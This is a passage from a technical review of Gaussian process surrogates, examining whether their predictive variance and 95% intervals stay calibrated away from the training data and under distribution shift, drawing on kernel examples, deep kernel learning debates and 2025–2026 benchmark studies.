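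They also give an example of intervals that are calibrated on average but wrong at particular inputs. Suppose the simulator returns the same value $c$ for every input $x$ between 0 and 1, and a surrogate predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean $c+\Phi^{-1}(x)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the standard normal quantile function. Over uniformly drawn inputs, this surrogate is perfectly calibrated, and its 95% intervals contain $c$ at exactly 95% of inputs. At $x=0.99$, however, the interval runs from $c+0.37$ to $c+4.29$, so an engineer interested in that input would always get an interval that misses $c$.

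## What happens to the variance away from the data?

Calibration on held-out runs does not guarantee calibration on inputs unlike those runs, so an engineer who extrapolates has to rely on the model's own variance. People usually trust a GP here because its variance rises as inputs move away from the data. With many common kernels, however, the variance rises only to a limit set by the kernel, while the prediction error can keep growing.

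### Why a variance that grows with distance is attractive

The kriging variance is the prior variance minus a weighted sum of the covariances between the new input and the runs. With a squared-exponential kernel, that sum shrinks as the input moves away from the runs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, compare the sum to a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely the data fill a region by adding up a bump centred on each data point. They loosely describe the variance as a constant minus the density of the data, and they expect the resemblance to weaken badly when there are many input variables.

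Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that a model's uncertainty needs to grow with distance from its training data. They consider the worst case, in which inputs and classes could be related in any way outside the training region. The best strategy is then to trust the model inside the region and give every class the same probability outside it. A GP classifier that returns to its prior far from the data does roughly this.

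The argument carries over poorly to regression. With ten classes, assigning 10% to each is a natural way to express ignorance, but a simulator's output may have no upper limit, so no particular interval width expresses ignorance. Far from the data, the GP uses the prior variance, which the engineer usually estimates from the simulator runs it was fitted to.

### Reversion to the prior

Suppose the true function is $1+x$, and the engineer's two runs gave 1 at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$. The kernel is squared-exponential with variance 1 and length-scale 1. The table gives the 95% intervals under two assumptions about the mean.

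| Input | True value | Mean known to be 0 | Constant mean, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.5$ | 1.5 | 1.31 to 1.99 | 1.12 to 1.88 |
| $x=2$ | 3 | −0.16 to 2.74 | 0.37 to 3.83 |
| $x=4$ | 5 | −1.94 to 1.98 | −1.11 to 4.14 |

With a known mean of zero, the interval contains the true value between the runs but misses it at both inputs beyond them. At $x=4$ the standard deviation has already reached its limit of 1, and the error is 5. At $x=10$ the standard deviation is still 1 and the error is 11. Estimating the kernel variance from the runs multiplies the standard deviation by only 1.43, which is not enough to cover the error even at $x=4$.

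Estimating a constant mean corrects the interval at $x=2$, because the prediction now returns to 1.5 instead of 0 and the variance includes uncertainty about the mean. But the standard deviation still cannot exceed 1.34, and the interval at $x=4$ again misses the true value. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) shows the same reversion to the mean for 15 noisy points from a straight line plus a cosine wave, and concludes that extrapolation needs either a non-zero mean function or a non-local kernel.

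Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, estimates the effect of events that reach a whole population at once, such as a Supreme Court ruling on handguns, by extrapolating the series from before the event. The paper interprets the standard deviation $s(x)$ at a new input $x$ as a measure of how far the past data leave the function's value there undetermined. Among functions whose norm in the kernel's function space is at most $B$, two that agree at every past input can differ at $x$ by at most $2B\,s(x)$, and some pair differs by exactly that much.

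The bound does not cover functions outside the class. The limit $B$ also confines a function to a fixed range, which $1+x$ eventually leaves, so no choice of $B$ makes the bound valid everywhere for that function. Cho counts this as approximation error, which the variance does not include.

### The runs cannot test correlation at longer distances

Runs within one unit of each other provide evidence about correlation at distances up to one unit. A prediction three units away from them depends on correlations at distances that no pair of runs has tested, so those correlations come from the kernel's formula.

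The two runs make this easy to see, because with a given kernel variance their likelihood depends only on the correlation between them. For a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 1, that correlation is 0.6065. It is the same for a Matérn kernel with a length-scale of 1.16,

$$k(x,x') = \left(1+\sqrt5\,r+\tfrac53 r^2\right)e^{-\sqrt5\,r}, \qquad r = \frac{|x-x'|}{1.16}$$

and for a kernel that repeats every three units,

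$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac23\sin^2\frac{\pi|x-x'|}{3}\right)$$

The data give no basis for choosing among these three kernels. The table also includes a linear kernel, $1+xx'$, and the sum of the squared-exponential kernel and a linear term, $xx'$. Each cell gives the prediction for a prior mean of zero, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Kernel | $x=0.5$ | $x=2$ | $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
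| Squared-exponential | 1.65 (0.17) | 1.29 (0.74) | 0.02 (1.00) |
| Matérn | 1.62 (0.25) | 1.27 (0.77) | 0.12 (1.00) |
| Periodic | 1.58 (0.33) | 1.13 (0.74) | 2.00 (0) |
| Linear | 1.50 (0) | 3.00 (0) | 5.00 (0) |
| Squared-exponential plus linear | 1.61 (0.18) | 2.29 (1.04) | 3.42 (2.67) |
| True value | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

The squared-exponential and Matérn kernels differ between the runs but behave almost identically far from them. Under the periodic kernel, $x=4$ is equivalent to $x=1$, so the prediction there is 2 with zero variance. The linear kernel also gives zero variance, and its prediction happens to be correct. If the true function were $1+x^2$, which passes through the same two runs, the output at $x=4$ would be 17, outside every interval in the last column.

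Cho uses a kernel that sums squared-exponential, periodic and linear parts, so that the uncertainty keeps growing with distance from the data. Adding a linear part here gives an interval from −1.8 to 8.7 at $x=4$, which contains 5. Growing uncertainty is a better default than a fixed ceiling, but the growth rate is still an assumption. Lawal and colleagues found that the choice of kernel, made on the old data, raised or lowered coverage under their hardest shifts by up to 47 percentage points.

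Several researchers have tried to build better long-range behaviour into the kernel. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, fit flexible kernels that can pick up repeating patterns, and use them to extend records of atmospheric carbon dioxide and airline passengers far past their end. *Stationarity without mean reversion in improper Gaussian processes* (2023) argues that all regular kernels that depend only on distance give predictions that revert to the mean, and proposes "improper" kernels that do not. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the mean and covariance from earlier functions of the same kind, such as learning curves that rise quickly and then flatten. Only this last approach adds evidence about long distances, because the earlier functions were observed there. That evidence helps if the new function resembles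 the earlier ones.

### How much larger can the error be outside?

Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, study models that see a physical system on one side of a phase transition and predict it on the other. They ask how much larger the mean squared error can be in the new region $Q$ than in the training region $P$. Suppose the error is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(x)$, such as 1, $x$ and $x^2$. Then the largest possible ratio is

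$$\Gamma = \max_{w}\frac{w^\top A_Q\,w}{w^\top A_P\,w}, \qquad A_R = E_{x\sim R}\big[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top\big]$$

which a program can compute as an eigenvalue without a single output from $Q$.

If training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and new inputs between 3 and 4, the mean square of a straight-line error can be up to 110 times larger in the new region. For a quadratic error, the ratio can reach about 15,000, so a typical error of 0.01 could become more than 1. The ratio grows with the flexibility of the error, and it has no limit for a rich kernel space, which contains functions that are tiny on the training region and large elsewhere. Wei and colleagues therefore cannot compute the ratio for a GP directly, so they replace the GP with a finite set of random features. The result is exact for the random-feature model but only approximate for the GP.

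These bounds hold if the error belongs to the chosen class. The engineer again has to assume something about the function beyond the data, but this assumption is at least explicit.

### A changed relation at familiar inputs

Distance from the data cannot reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outputs if the inputs stay the same. Suppose the true function changes from $1+x$ to $2+x$ after the engineer has made the two runs. At $x=0.5$ the GP still predicts 1.65 with a standard deviation of 0.17, but the output is now 2.5, almost five standard deviations away. The variance is unchanged because the kernel and the locations of the runs are unchanged. More runs under the old relation would narrow the interval and increase the error measured in standard deviations. The air-quality sensor described earlier is an example.

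An engineer who suspects the cause can add the season as another input, so that winter readings lie some distance from the summer ones. But if all the runs come from summer, they have the same value for that input, so the likelihood does not depend on its length-scale and the engineer has to guess it. The standard deviation at $x=0.5$ is 0.20 if winter is a tenth of a length-scale away from summer, and 0.80 if it is one length-scale away.

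Cho uses the term "identification error" for the error caused by a change in the underlying relation, and separates it from the part that the variance controls. The typical danger is an unrecorded factor that was constant in the past and then began to change. Cho recommends checking the predictions by assuming the event happened earlier and comparing them with outcomes already on record. A failed check reveals a problem, but a passed check proves little, because the checks look only one step ahead and can't detect a factor that was constant in the past.

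### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A GP on neural features can fail to detect an unfamiliar input if the network gives it the same features as familiar ones, a problem called feature collapse. Tangsali and colleagues warn of this for their own GP output layer. Researchers dispute whether training encourages the collapse.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) analyse the GP likelihood in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They write the covariance matrix as $\sigma_f^2\hat K$, where $\sigma_f^2$ is an adjustable amplitude and any noise variance is scaled into $\hat K$. At the best amplitude, the data-fit term equals $-n/2$ for every network. They conclude that training improves the likelihood mainly through the determinant term, which rewards high correlation between all the points, even unrelated ones.

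Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best amplitude is itself a measure of fit,

$$\hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac1n\,\mathbf y^\top\hat K^{-1}\mathbf y$$

and that it rises when the network correlates points whose outputs differ. They add that the original argument would apply equally to an ordinary squared-exponential kernel, which would then always choose enormous length-scales, and in practice it does not.

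The two-run example supports the reply, because the likelihood there peaks at a correlation of 0.8 and falls as the correlation approaches 1. But a flexible network, unlike an ordinary kernel, can rearrange the inputs. If it gives every input a feature equal to its output, the outputs form a straight line over the feature, however jagged they were before. With four or more noise-free runs and a squared-exponential kernel, the likelihood then grows without limit as the length-scale increases and all the correlations approach 1. So Wilson and colleagues are right that high correlation is not inevitable, but a network with enough freedom can reach it, and Ober and colleagues observed it.

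In their example, with 200 points and one input, the correlations were close to 1 everywhere. The fit was jagged between the points and extrapolated wildly beyond them, and an ordinary network with the same layers overfitted less. On photographs of faces, a deep kernel predicted age with a root mean squared error of 0.04 on the training images and 0.40 on the test images, in standardized units. Training on small random batches reduced the overfitting on most data sets. Averaging over the network's weights, instead of choosing the best ones, removed the overfitting in the small example and gave even wider intervals outside the data than an ordinary GP. This averaging was too slow for the image data, so they used a faster approximation there. Wilson and colleagues agree that maximizing the likelihood can overfit, and recommend alternatives such as training the network first and then freezing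 it.

### Forcing the network to preserve distance

Another remedy restricts the network. Liu and colleagues require its features $h(x)$ to satisfy

$$L_1\|x-x'\| \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L_2\|x-x'\|$$

for positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from moving the features far. In their spectral-normalized neural GP, each layer adds a correction to its input, and the software rescales the weights so that the correction cannot stretch distances too much. If it stretches them by a factor of at most $c<1$, the layer satisfies the condition with $L_1=1-c$ and $L_2=1+c$.

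The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For ten layers with $c=0.5$, the limits are 0.001 and 58, so two inputs one length-scale apart could end up a thousandth of a length-scale apart.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained deep kernels on photographs of animals and vehicles and then checked whether photographs of house numbers received higher uncertainty. Their score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One deep kernel scored 0.498 without the restriction and 0.959 with it, and another rose from 0.876 to 0.958. Classification accuracy was at least 93% in every case, so accuracy on familiar images gave no hint of the failure.

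The comparison overstates the effect of the restriction, because the unrestricted models also used a different network architecture. A standard classifier with the same architecture as the restricted models, and no GP, scored 0.932. The restriction's guarantee also did not apply, because Van Amersfoort and colleagues let the weights stretch distances by a factor of up to 3, which makes the lower limit $1-c$ negative. They did this because tighter limits reduced accuracy. They acknowledge that layers that shrink an image also break the condition, and *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) confirms that this shrinking brings feature collapse back. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues that tight limits can also crowd the features together. The restriction is still used, for example in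 *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026).

The GP layer can also lose variance on its own. Liu and colleagues approximate it with a fixed number of random features, which makes it much like a linear regression, and enough data will determine all of its coefficients. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained such a model on a thousand points and on a million from the same distribution. With a thousand points, the interval was wide outside the data, but with a million it was as narrow there as inside. Inducing points avoid this if the software computes the whole variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) points out that some implementations omit part of it, and the variance then falls to zero far from the data, much as with the subset of regressors described earlier.

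### Kernels that match wide neural networks

Many researchers hoped that a Bayesian neural network, which averages over all weights that fit the data, would detect unfamiliar inputs without any such restrictions. D'Angelo and Henning tested this with networks so wide that they become exact GPs, whose kernel depends on the activation function. For one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged) and prior variances of 1, the kernel is

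$$k(x,x') = 1 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(|x-x'| + (\pi-\theta)(1+xx')\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors $(1,x)$ and $(1,x')$. The prior variance, $1.5+x^2/2$, depends on the distance from zero, so the reading of the variance as a constant minus the data density no longer applies.

With runs at 0 and 1, this kernel gives a standard deviation of 1.12 at $x=4$, three units beyond the last run. With runs at 4 and 5, it gives 0.09 at $x=8$, also three units beyond the last run. The squared-exponential kernel gives 1.00 in both cases. A network's bends tend to lie near zero, so under the model the function almost certainly continues in a straight line far from zero.

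In experiments with handwritten digits, D'Angelo and Henning found much lower uncertainty for one picture of clothing than for one of the familiar digits. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like infinitely wide ones. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that Bayesian inference alone does not detect unfamiliar inputs, and illustrate this with a model that allows only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one function, no uncertainty remains at any input, however unfamiliar.

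Neural networks can have a suitable kernel. D'Angelo and Henning show that cosine activations give a kernel close to the squared-exponential, and Liu and colleagues get a similar result with a GP output layer. In both cases, the ability to detect inputs far from the data follows from the chosen kernel, which is consistent with the objection.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that predicting well can conflict with detecting inputs outside the data. On periodic data, a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared-exponential, but its uncertainty did not grow outside the data. This is reasonable if the pattern continues there, but otherwise the model gives no warning that its predictions may be wrong.

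Experiments by Wei and colleagues suggest that the conflict need not be complete. Their GPs, with kernels built from simple parts, recovered the behaviour of physical systems across a phase transition, where standard neural networks mostly failed. Inside the training region, the GP variance matched the squared error. Beyond the transition, it was about ten times too small for a model of a magnet and five times too small for measurements on a superconductor, so the standard deviations were roughly a third and a half of the typical error, respectively. The variance still rose and fell with the error, so it showed where the predictions were worst even though the intervals were much too narrow.

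## Do the intervals keep their coverage under distribution shift?

The intervals mostly do not keep their coverage under distribution shift. In a 2026 test on seven engineering data sets, nominal 95% intervals from a GP contained 93% of outputs when the test cases resembled the training data, but only 70% when the cases came from conditions outside it. A second 2026 study, on surrogates for cars and aircraft wings, found modest losses of coverage on new car shapes and much worse intervals for wings at new angles. The GP did better than most other methods in the first study but lost the most coverage on new cars in the second.

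### A benchmark with three levels of shift

Lawal and colleagues compared twelve ways of making 95% intervals. For each data set, they chose a variable along which an engineer might plausibly extrapolate, such as the age of the concrete, and divided the cases in three ways. The table gives the division for the hardest level.

| Data set | Predicted output | Training cases | Hard-shift test cases |
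|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Strength | Up to 28 days old | Older than 28 days |
| Buildings | Heating load | Glazing ratio up to 25% | Glazing ratio of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht hulls | Resistance in water | Low and medium speeds | High speeds |
| Ship's gas turbine | Compressor wear | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
| Jet engines | Remaining life | One type of fault | An additional type of fault |
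| Air-quality sensor | Carbon monoxide | Before December 2004 | From December 2004 |

The first five rows are tests of extrapolation, and the last two are conditional shifts.

At the easiest level, the test cases are a random 30% of the training conditions. The mild level mixes the conditions unevenly. A case whose shift variable lies $z$ standard deviations above the average enters the training side with probability

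$$P(\text{training}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5z}}$$

and otherwise joins the test side. An hour of average temperature at the power plant has a 50% chance of being a training case, an hour one standard deviation warmer has an 18% chance, and an hour two standard deviations warmer has a 5% chance. The model therefore sees some hot hours, but far fewer than it will meet in the test. The jet engines have no such variable, so there the training side gets a random fifth of the engines with the additional fault.

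The GP compares cases by their raw inputs, which include the shift variable in the five extrapolation data sets. Lawal and colleagues chose its kernel from one squared-exponential and two Matérn kernels by interval score on held-out training cases. They tuned every method on training conditions only, because an engineer has no other data before deployment. Each training set had at most 3,000 cases, and they ran each experiment five times with different random splits.

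### Coverage at each level

The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, averaged over the seven data sets, for seven of the twelve methods. The worst band is the group of test cases with the lowest coverage. The last column is the average interval width as a share of the target's range.

| Method | Same conditions | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst band | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
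|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| GP with conformal scaling | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Network with dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Plain split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |

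The network with dropout makes 100 predictions for each input, switching off a random set of its units each time, and the spread of the predictions widens the interval. Conformalized quantile regression predicts the 2.5% and 97.5% points directly, then adjusts them using held-out errors. The GP with conformal scaling multiplies its standard deviation by a factor taken from held-out errors.

Under mild shift, coverage for the GP with conformal scaling stayed close to 95%, and its worst band was only four points below its average. Its intervals widen where training cases are sparse, and conformal scaling uses held-out errors to correct their overall width. The plain GP's intervals also widen there, but on some data sets they were too narrow even without shift, with coverage of 86% on the jet engines. Plain split conformal intervals do not widen for unusual cases, and their coverage fell to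 79% in the worst band.

Under hard shift, the two GP methods had the highest coverage of the eleven methods that always return an interval, but also the widest intervals. Width accounts for much of the difference in coverage. The eleven methods did not differ detectably under hard shift in interval score, which penalizes both width and misses. The plain GP had an average rank of 5.7 and the conformally scaled GP an average rank of 5. A comparison on seven data sets has little power, so real differences could still exist.

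### The averages hide very different results

The GP with conformal scaling covered 100% of the older concrete and 99% of the jet engines with the additional fault, but only 32% of the faster yachts. The plain GP and its conformal version were the only two of the eleven methods whose loss of coverage under hard shift was not statistically significant, because the loss was inconsistent. The plain GP still lost 23 percentage points of coverage on average.

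The growth in point-prediction error explains much of the variation in coverage loss. Under hard shift, the typical method's root mean squared error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power plant and the jet engines, 2 on the air-quality sensor, 3.6 on concrete, 5.6 on the buildings, 14 on the gas turbine and 70 on the yachts. Across all pairs of method and data set, error growth had a rank correlation of 0.74 with coverage loss. Coverage averaged 46% on the five extrapolation data sets and 81% on the two with conditional shift. A conditional shift, which changes the relation between inputs and output, is harder to detect than extrapolation, but it did less damage in these two cases.

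A smaller error did not guarantee better coverage. Under hard shift, plain split conformal prediction had the lowest average error of all the methods, 18% of the target's range against 21% for the GP, but its coverage was 22 percentage points lower than the GP's because its intervals did not widen.

The models extrapolated differently on the buildings data. Heating load rises with the share of glazing, and the test buildings have 40% glazing, more than any in the training data. In one run, the observed average at 40% was 25.4 kWh per square metre. Two tree-based models predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, because a decision tree returns a constant beyond its last split. The ensemble of networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. The GP reverted towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9, the least accurate of these predictions. But its intervals widened, and over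 five runs they contained 48% of the outputs, compared with 2% to 4% for the tree-based methods.

### What the choice of kernel did

On the gas turbine, the intervals from a GP with a squared-exponential kernel covered every test case at the higher speeds, but they were on average 1.99 times as wide as the target's entire range. That width corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the range, compared with 0.29 of the range for a target spread evenly over it. Using the lowest and highest possible values as the interval for every case would have given the same coverage with half the width.

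Tuning replaced that kernel with a Matérn kernel in all five runs. Coverage fell to 80%, although the intervals were still 1.39 times as wide as the range. Intervals that wide can miss only if their centres are far from the truth or if some are much narrower than the average. With conformal scaling, the same kernel change cut coverage from 100% to 54%.

On the buildings, by contrast, tuning raised coverage from 8% to 48% for the plain GP and from 25% to 72% for the conformally scaled GP. Nothing in the training data showed that tuning would help on one data set and hurt on the other. As described earlier, runs close together cannot test what a kernel assumes about long distances.

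Lawal and colleagues also checked whether gains from tuning carry over to the test set. For eight methods, they compared the improvement in interval score on held-out training cases with the improvement on the test set. The rank correlation was 0.33 without shift, 0.40 under mild shift and 0.04 under hard shift, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Under hard shift, the tuned model beat the default settings in 49% of cases, about the rate expected by chance. Individual results changed substantially in both directions. For the conformally scaled GP, the tuned kernel made the interval score 419% worse on the gas turbine and 60% better on the buildings.

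With all three candidate kernels, the prediction returns to the prior mean far from the data. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a GP with a trend or a linear part in its kernel, either of which would continue a slope. A straight-line trend might have predicted well on the buildings data and badly on the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply at high speed.

### A sensor's first winter

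The air-quality sensor was the mildest of the hard shifts for most methods, with coverage between 71% and 92%. The two GP methods had the lowest coverage, at 71% and 72%. As described earlier, distance from the data does not help detect this shift, so the GP methods lost the advantage they had on the extrapolation data sets.

The inputs gave the other methods no warning either, so this does not explain why the GP did worse. Lawal and colleagues give no reason. The overall scale of the GP's uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, since conformal scaling corrects it for the earlier months and the result was almost the same. One possible cause is that the GP assumes the same noise level for all inputs, while the errors of a cheap sensor may depend on the concentration. Conformalized quantile regression allows for this, and it kept its coverage much better.

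Lawal and colleagues also followed coverage through the winter for one run. On held-out hours from the months before December, every method they followed covered 93% to 97%. From December to March, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the GP, 77% to 84% for the ensemble, and 86% to 93% for conformalized quantile regression. Coverage fell in the first winter month and did not recover, so an engineer who validated the sensor in the autumn would not have seen the drop.

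### Calibrating on cases that are too similar

Coverage can also fall without any shift in conditions if the calibration cases are too similar to the training cases. Each jet engine contributes many records, one per flight cycle. Lawal and colleagues normally put all of an engine's records in either the training set or the calibration set. They then repeated the experiment with records assigned at random, so that the calibration set contained engines that were also in the training set.

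The errors on those engines were too small. On new engines with the same fault type, the coverage of the conformally scaled GP fell from 96% to 91% overall and from 91% to 80% in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals also became about 30% narrower, which looks like an improvement unless they are checked on new engines. The same problem arises with replicated simulator runs, as described earlier.

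### Car bodies the surrogate had not seen

Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a surrogate with a GP output layer on fastback cars only. They tested it on 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot behind the rear window, and 100 estate cars, whose roof continues to the tail. They treated the notchback as the smaller change. They compared the surrogate with the same network using dropout, with 20 predictions for each car, and with an ensemble of five networks.

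The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at points on the car's surface, averaged over pressure and the three components of friction. The first figure in each cell is for the original intervals, and the second is for the intervals after their standard deviations were multiplied by factors fitted on 100 other fastbacks.

| Method | Fastbacks | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|
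| GP output layer | 90.0%, 94.9% | 87.5%, 92.7% | 85.5%, 91.1% |
| Network with dropout | 51.1%, 94.8% | 48.8%, 93.3% | 48.2%, 92.9% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 68.1%, 95.4% | 66.2%, 94.7% | 66.6%, 94.7% |

Before rescaling, the GP layer's coverage was by far the closest to 95%. The other two methods measure only the disagreement among their predictions, which misses errors the predictions share, and they needed rescaling factors of 2.6 to 5.0. After rescaling, all three had accurate coverage on fastbacks, but the GP lost the most coverage on both new body styles. Tangsali and colleagues trained the GP and dropout models three times each, and the GP's intervals also degraded more than dropout's in the repeated runs.

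The ensemble's advantage comes partly from its wider intervals. On fastbacks, its average standard deviation was 5.23 before rescaling, and the smallest rescaling factor for any output was 2.61, so the rescaled average was at least 13.6. The GP's average was 9.35 and its largest factor was 1.40, so its rescaled average was at most 13.1. Tangsali and colleagues also scored each method by the probability density it gave to the true value, a measure that favors narrow intervals as well as calibrated ones. After rescaling, the GP layer had the best score on all three body styles, including those where its coverage was lowest.

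### Uncertainty that grows less than the error

To see whether the intervals responded to the new shapes, Tangsali and colleagues compared two ratios. One is how much the average standard deviation rises from the familiar cases to the new ones, and the other is how much the prediction error rises. They call the quotient the growth ratio:

$$\text{growth ratio} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}/\sigma_{\text{familiar}}}{\text{RMSE}_{\text{new}}/\text{RMSE}_{\text{familiar}}}$$

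A value below 1 means that uncertainty has not kept up with error. The table gives the changes for surface pressure, relative to fastbacks.

| Method | Notchbacks: error | Notchbacks: uncertainty | Estate cars: error | Estate cars: uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP output layer | +4.5% | +0.1% | +23.5% | +3.9% |
| Network with dropout | +4.9% | −1.2% | +18.3% | +2.9% |
| Ensemble of five networks | +3.7% | +0.7% | +34.6% | +10.8% |

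The growth ratio was below 1 in every case, from 0.82 to 0.97. Rescaling the uncertainty cannot improve this ratio, because it multiplies the uncertainty on familiar and new cars by the same factor. Calibrating on familiar cases can therefore correct how large the intervals are there, but not how much they widen elsewhere.

Coverage can stay high even when the growth ratio is low. On estate cars the ensemble had the lowest ratio, 0.82, yet kept 94.7% coverage. The ratio is for pressure only, while the coverage figure averages all four outputs. The ratio also compares two averages, and the ensemble's uncertainty may have grown mainly at the points where its errors grew.

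### Airfoils beyond the training angles

Tangsali and colleagues ran a second test on simulated air flow around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They trained on 645 cases with angles of attack between −2.48 and 12.45 degrees, fitted the rescaling factors on 159 other cases from the same range, and tested on 196 cases whose range extended about 2.5 degrees further at each end.

The test of the intervals was the standardized error, which is the prediction error divided by the predicted standard deviation. Its root mean square should be 1. For the GP layer, it was 1.09 on familiar angles before any rescaling, but 4.66 at the new angles even after rescaling. For the network with dropout, it rose from 1.18 on familiar angles to 2.05 at the new ones.

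Dropout's smaller rise is less impressive because its relative prediction error was already 18% on familiar angles, compared with 19% on new ones. The GP model's error rose from 8.5% to 15%, whereas the same network without a GP layer went from 8.2% to 9.8%, so adding the GP layer made the predictions themselves less accurate on new angles. This may be because a GP layer pulls its output towards a fixed mean when the features move away from its inducing points, but Tangsali and colleagues did not test that explanation.

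The growth ratios here were 0.70 for the GP and 0.77 for dropout. If the GP's uncertainty had been 30% too small relative to the error at every point, the standardized error would have risen to about 1.4. Since it rose to 4.66, much of the increase must have come from points where the model predicted small errors and made large ones. The paper gives no coverage for the new angles, and coverage can't be calculated from the standardized error. For example, a thousand points with errors of one predicted standard deviation and a single point with an error of 100 predicted standard deviations would give a root mean square of 3.3.

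In the crash simulations described earlier, rescaling raised the GP's coverage at selected points in the cabin from 83% to 93%, but the intervals for the two crashes with the largest errors were still no wider than those for the rest.

### Why the GP ranks differently in the two studies

The two GPs measure distance in different spaces. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the kernel compares a handful of physical inputs, and most of the hard shifts move one of these outside its training range. A hotter day is then far from the cooler training days, so the variance has to rise. The sensor data fit this explanation, because the date is not an input there and the GP lost its advantage.

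In the car surrogate, the kernel compares 17 numbers that the network computes for each surface point. Much of an estate car's surface, such as the bonnet and front doors, resembles that of a fastback, and training on fastbacks did not push the network to encode the differences at the rear as large distances. The GP's standard deviation was slightly lower on notchbacks than on the fastbacks it had trained on, 0.87 against 0.89.

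The GP also contributes little to that model's total uncertainty, since its standard deviation is only about a tenth of the total. For the total to match the 23.5% rise in pressure error on estate cars, the GP's standard deviation would have had to grow nearly eightfold, but it grew by about 4%. Coverage in the car study therefore mainly tests a second network's estimates of error size, and that network was trained only on fastbacks.

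The comparisons differ in severity. The pressure error on estate cars rose by a quarter, while the benchmark's extrapolation tests multiplied the typical error by between 1.4 and 70. The GP layer's 91% coverage on estate cars is therefore not evidence that learned features extrapolate better than raw inputs. On the airfoils, where the extrapolation was more demanding, the layer's intervals were far too narrow.

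### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

In one study of galaxies, the intervals were accurate until the inputs became unfamiliar. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (Paulin, Jung and Benczúr, 2026) predicts a galaxy's redshift, a measure of its distance, from its brightness in several colours, using a GP with a deep kernel to model the whole probability distribution. When the test galaxies resembled the training ones and were split by brightness into ten equal groups, the 90% intervals contained between 89.0% and 90.6% of the redshifts in each group.

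They then tested the model on a sample in which 95% of the galaxies had a brightness or colour outside the central 99.8% of the training range. The calibration error, measured as the largest gap between stated and actual probabilities, rose from 0.004 to 0.22. The error of a large network pretrained on artificial data sets rose from 0.005 to 0.12. Far from the training galaxies, the GP returns to its prior, as described earlier, so its contribution shrinks towards zero and the model gives nearly the same distribution to every galaxy. But Paulin and colleagues found that the GP's contribution shrank almost as much on another distant sample, where the model did only slightly worse than the network, so the shrinkage cannot be the only cause of the poor calibration.

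Stacking GPs does not remove the problem. *Evaluating Uncertainty in Deep Gaussian Processes* (van der Lende, Ferrao and Müller-Hof, 2025) tested deep GPs, in which each layer of GPs feeds its output to the next, on measurements of 45,730 protein structures. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over many confidence levels. Without shift, it was 0.13 for a standard deep GP, 0.11 for an ensemble of networks and 0.03 for the deep sigma point process, a variant that replaces random sampling with a few learned points.

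They then disturbed the test inputs in five ways, including added noise, outliers and values set to zero. The errors of both GP models rose with the size of the disturbance, while the ensemble's stayed near 0.11. The abstract calls the ensemble the more robust method, and the conclusion favours the sigma point process. Both judgements are defensible, because the ensemble's error changed least but the sigma point process had the lowest error at most levels of disturbance. These disturbances also differ from extrapolation. The inputs had been standardized, so setting a value to zero replaces it with the average, which should not by itself make a GP more uncertain.

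The method used to fit a GP may matter as much as the kernel. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (Zheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPs to classify tissue images as cancerous or healthy, based on features from a network pretrained on about 40 million pathology images. The GPs were trained on images from three hospitals and tested on images from another. At the new hospital, a GP fitted by sampling had a calibration error of 0.021, compared with 0.173 for a variational GP with inducing points. The two separated cancerous from healthy images almost equally well, so they differed mainly in their predicted probabilities.

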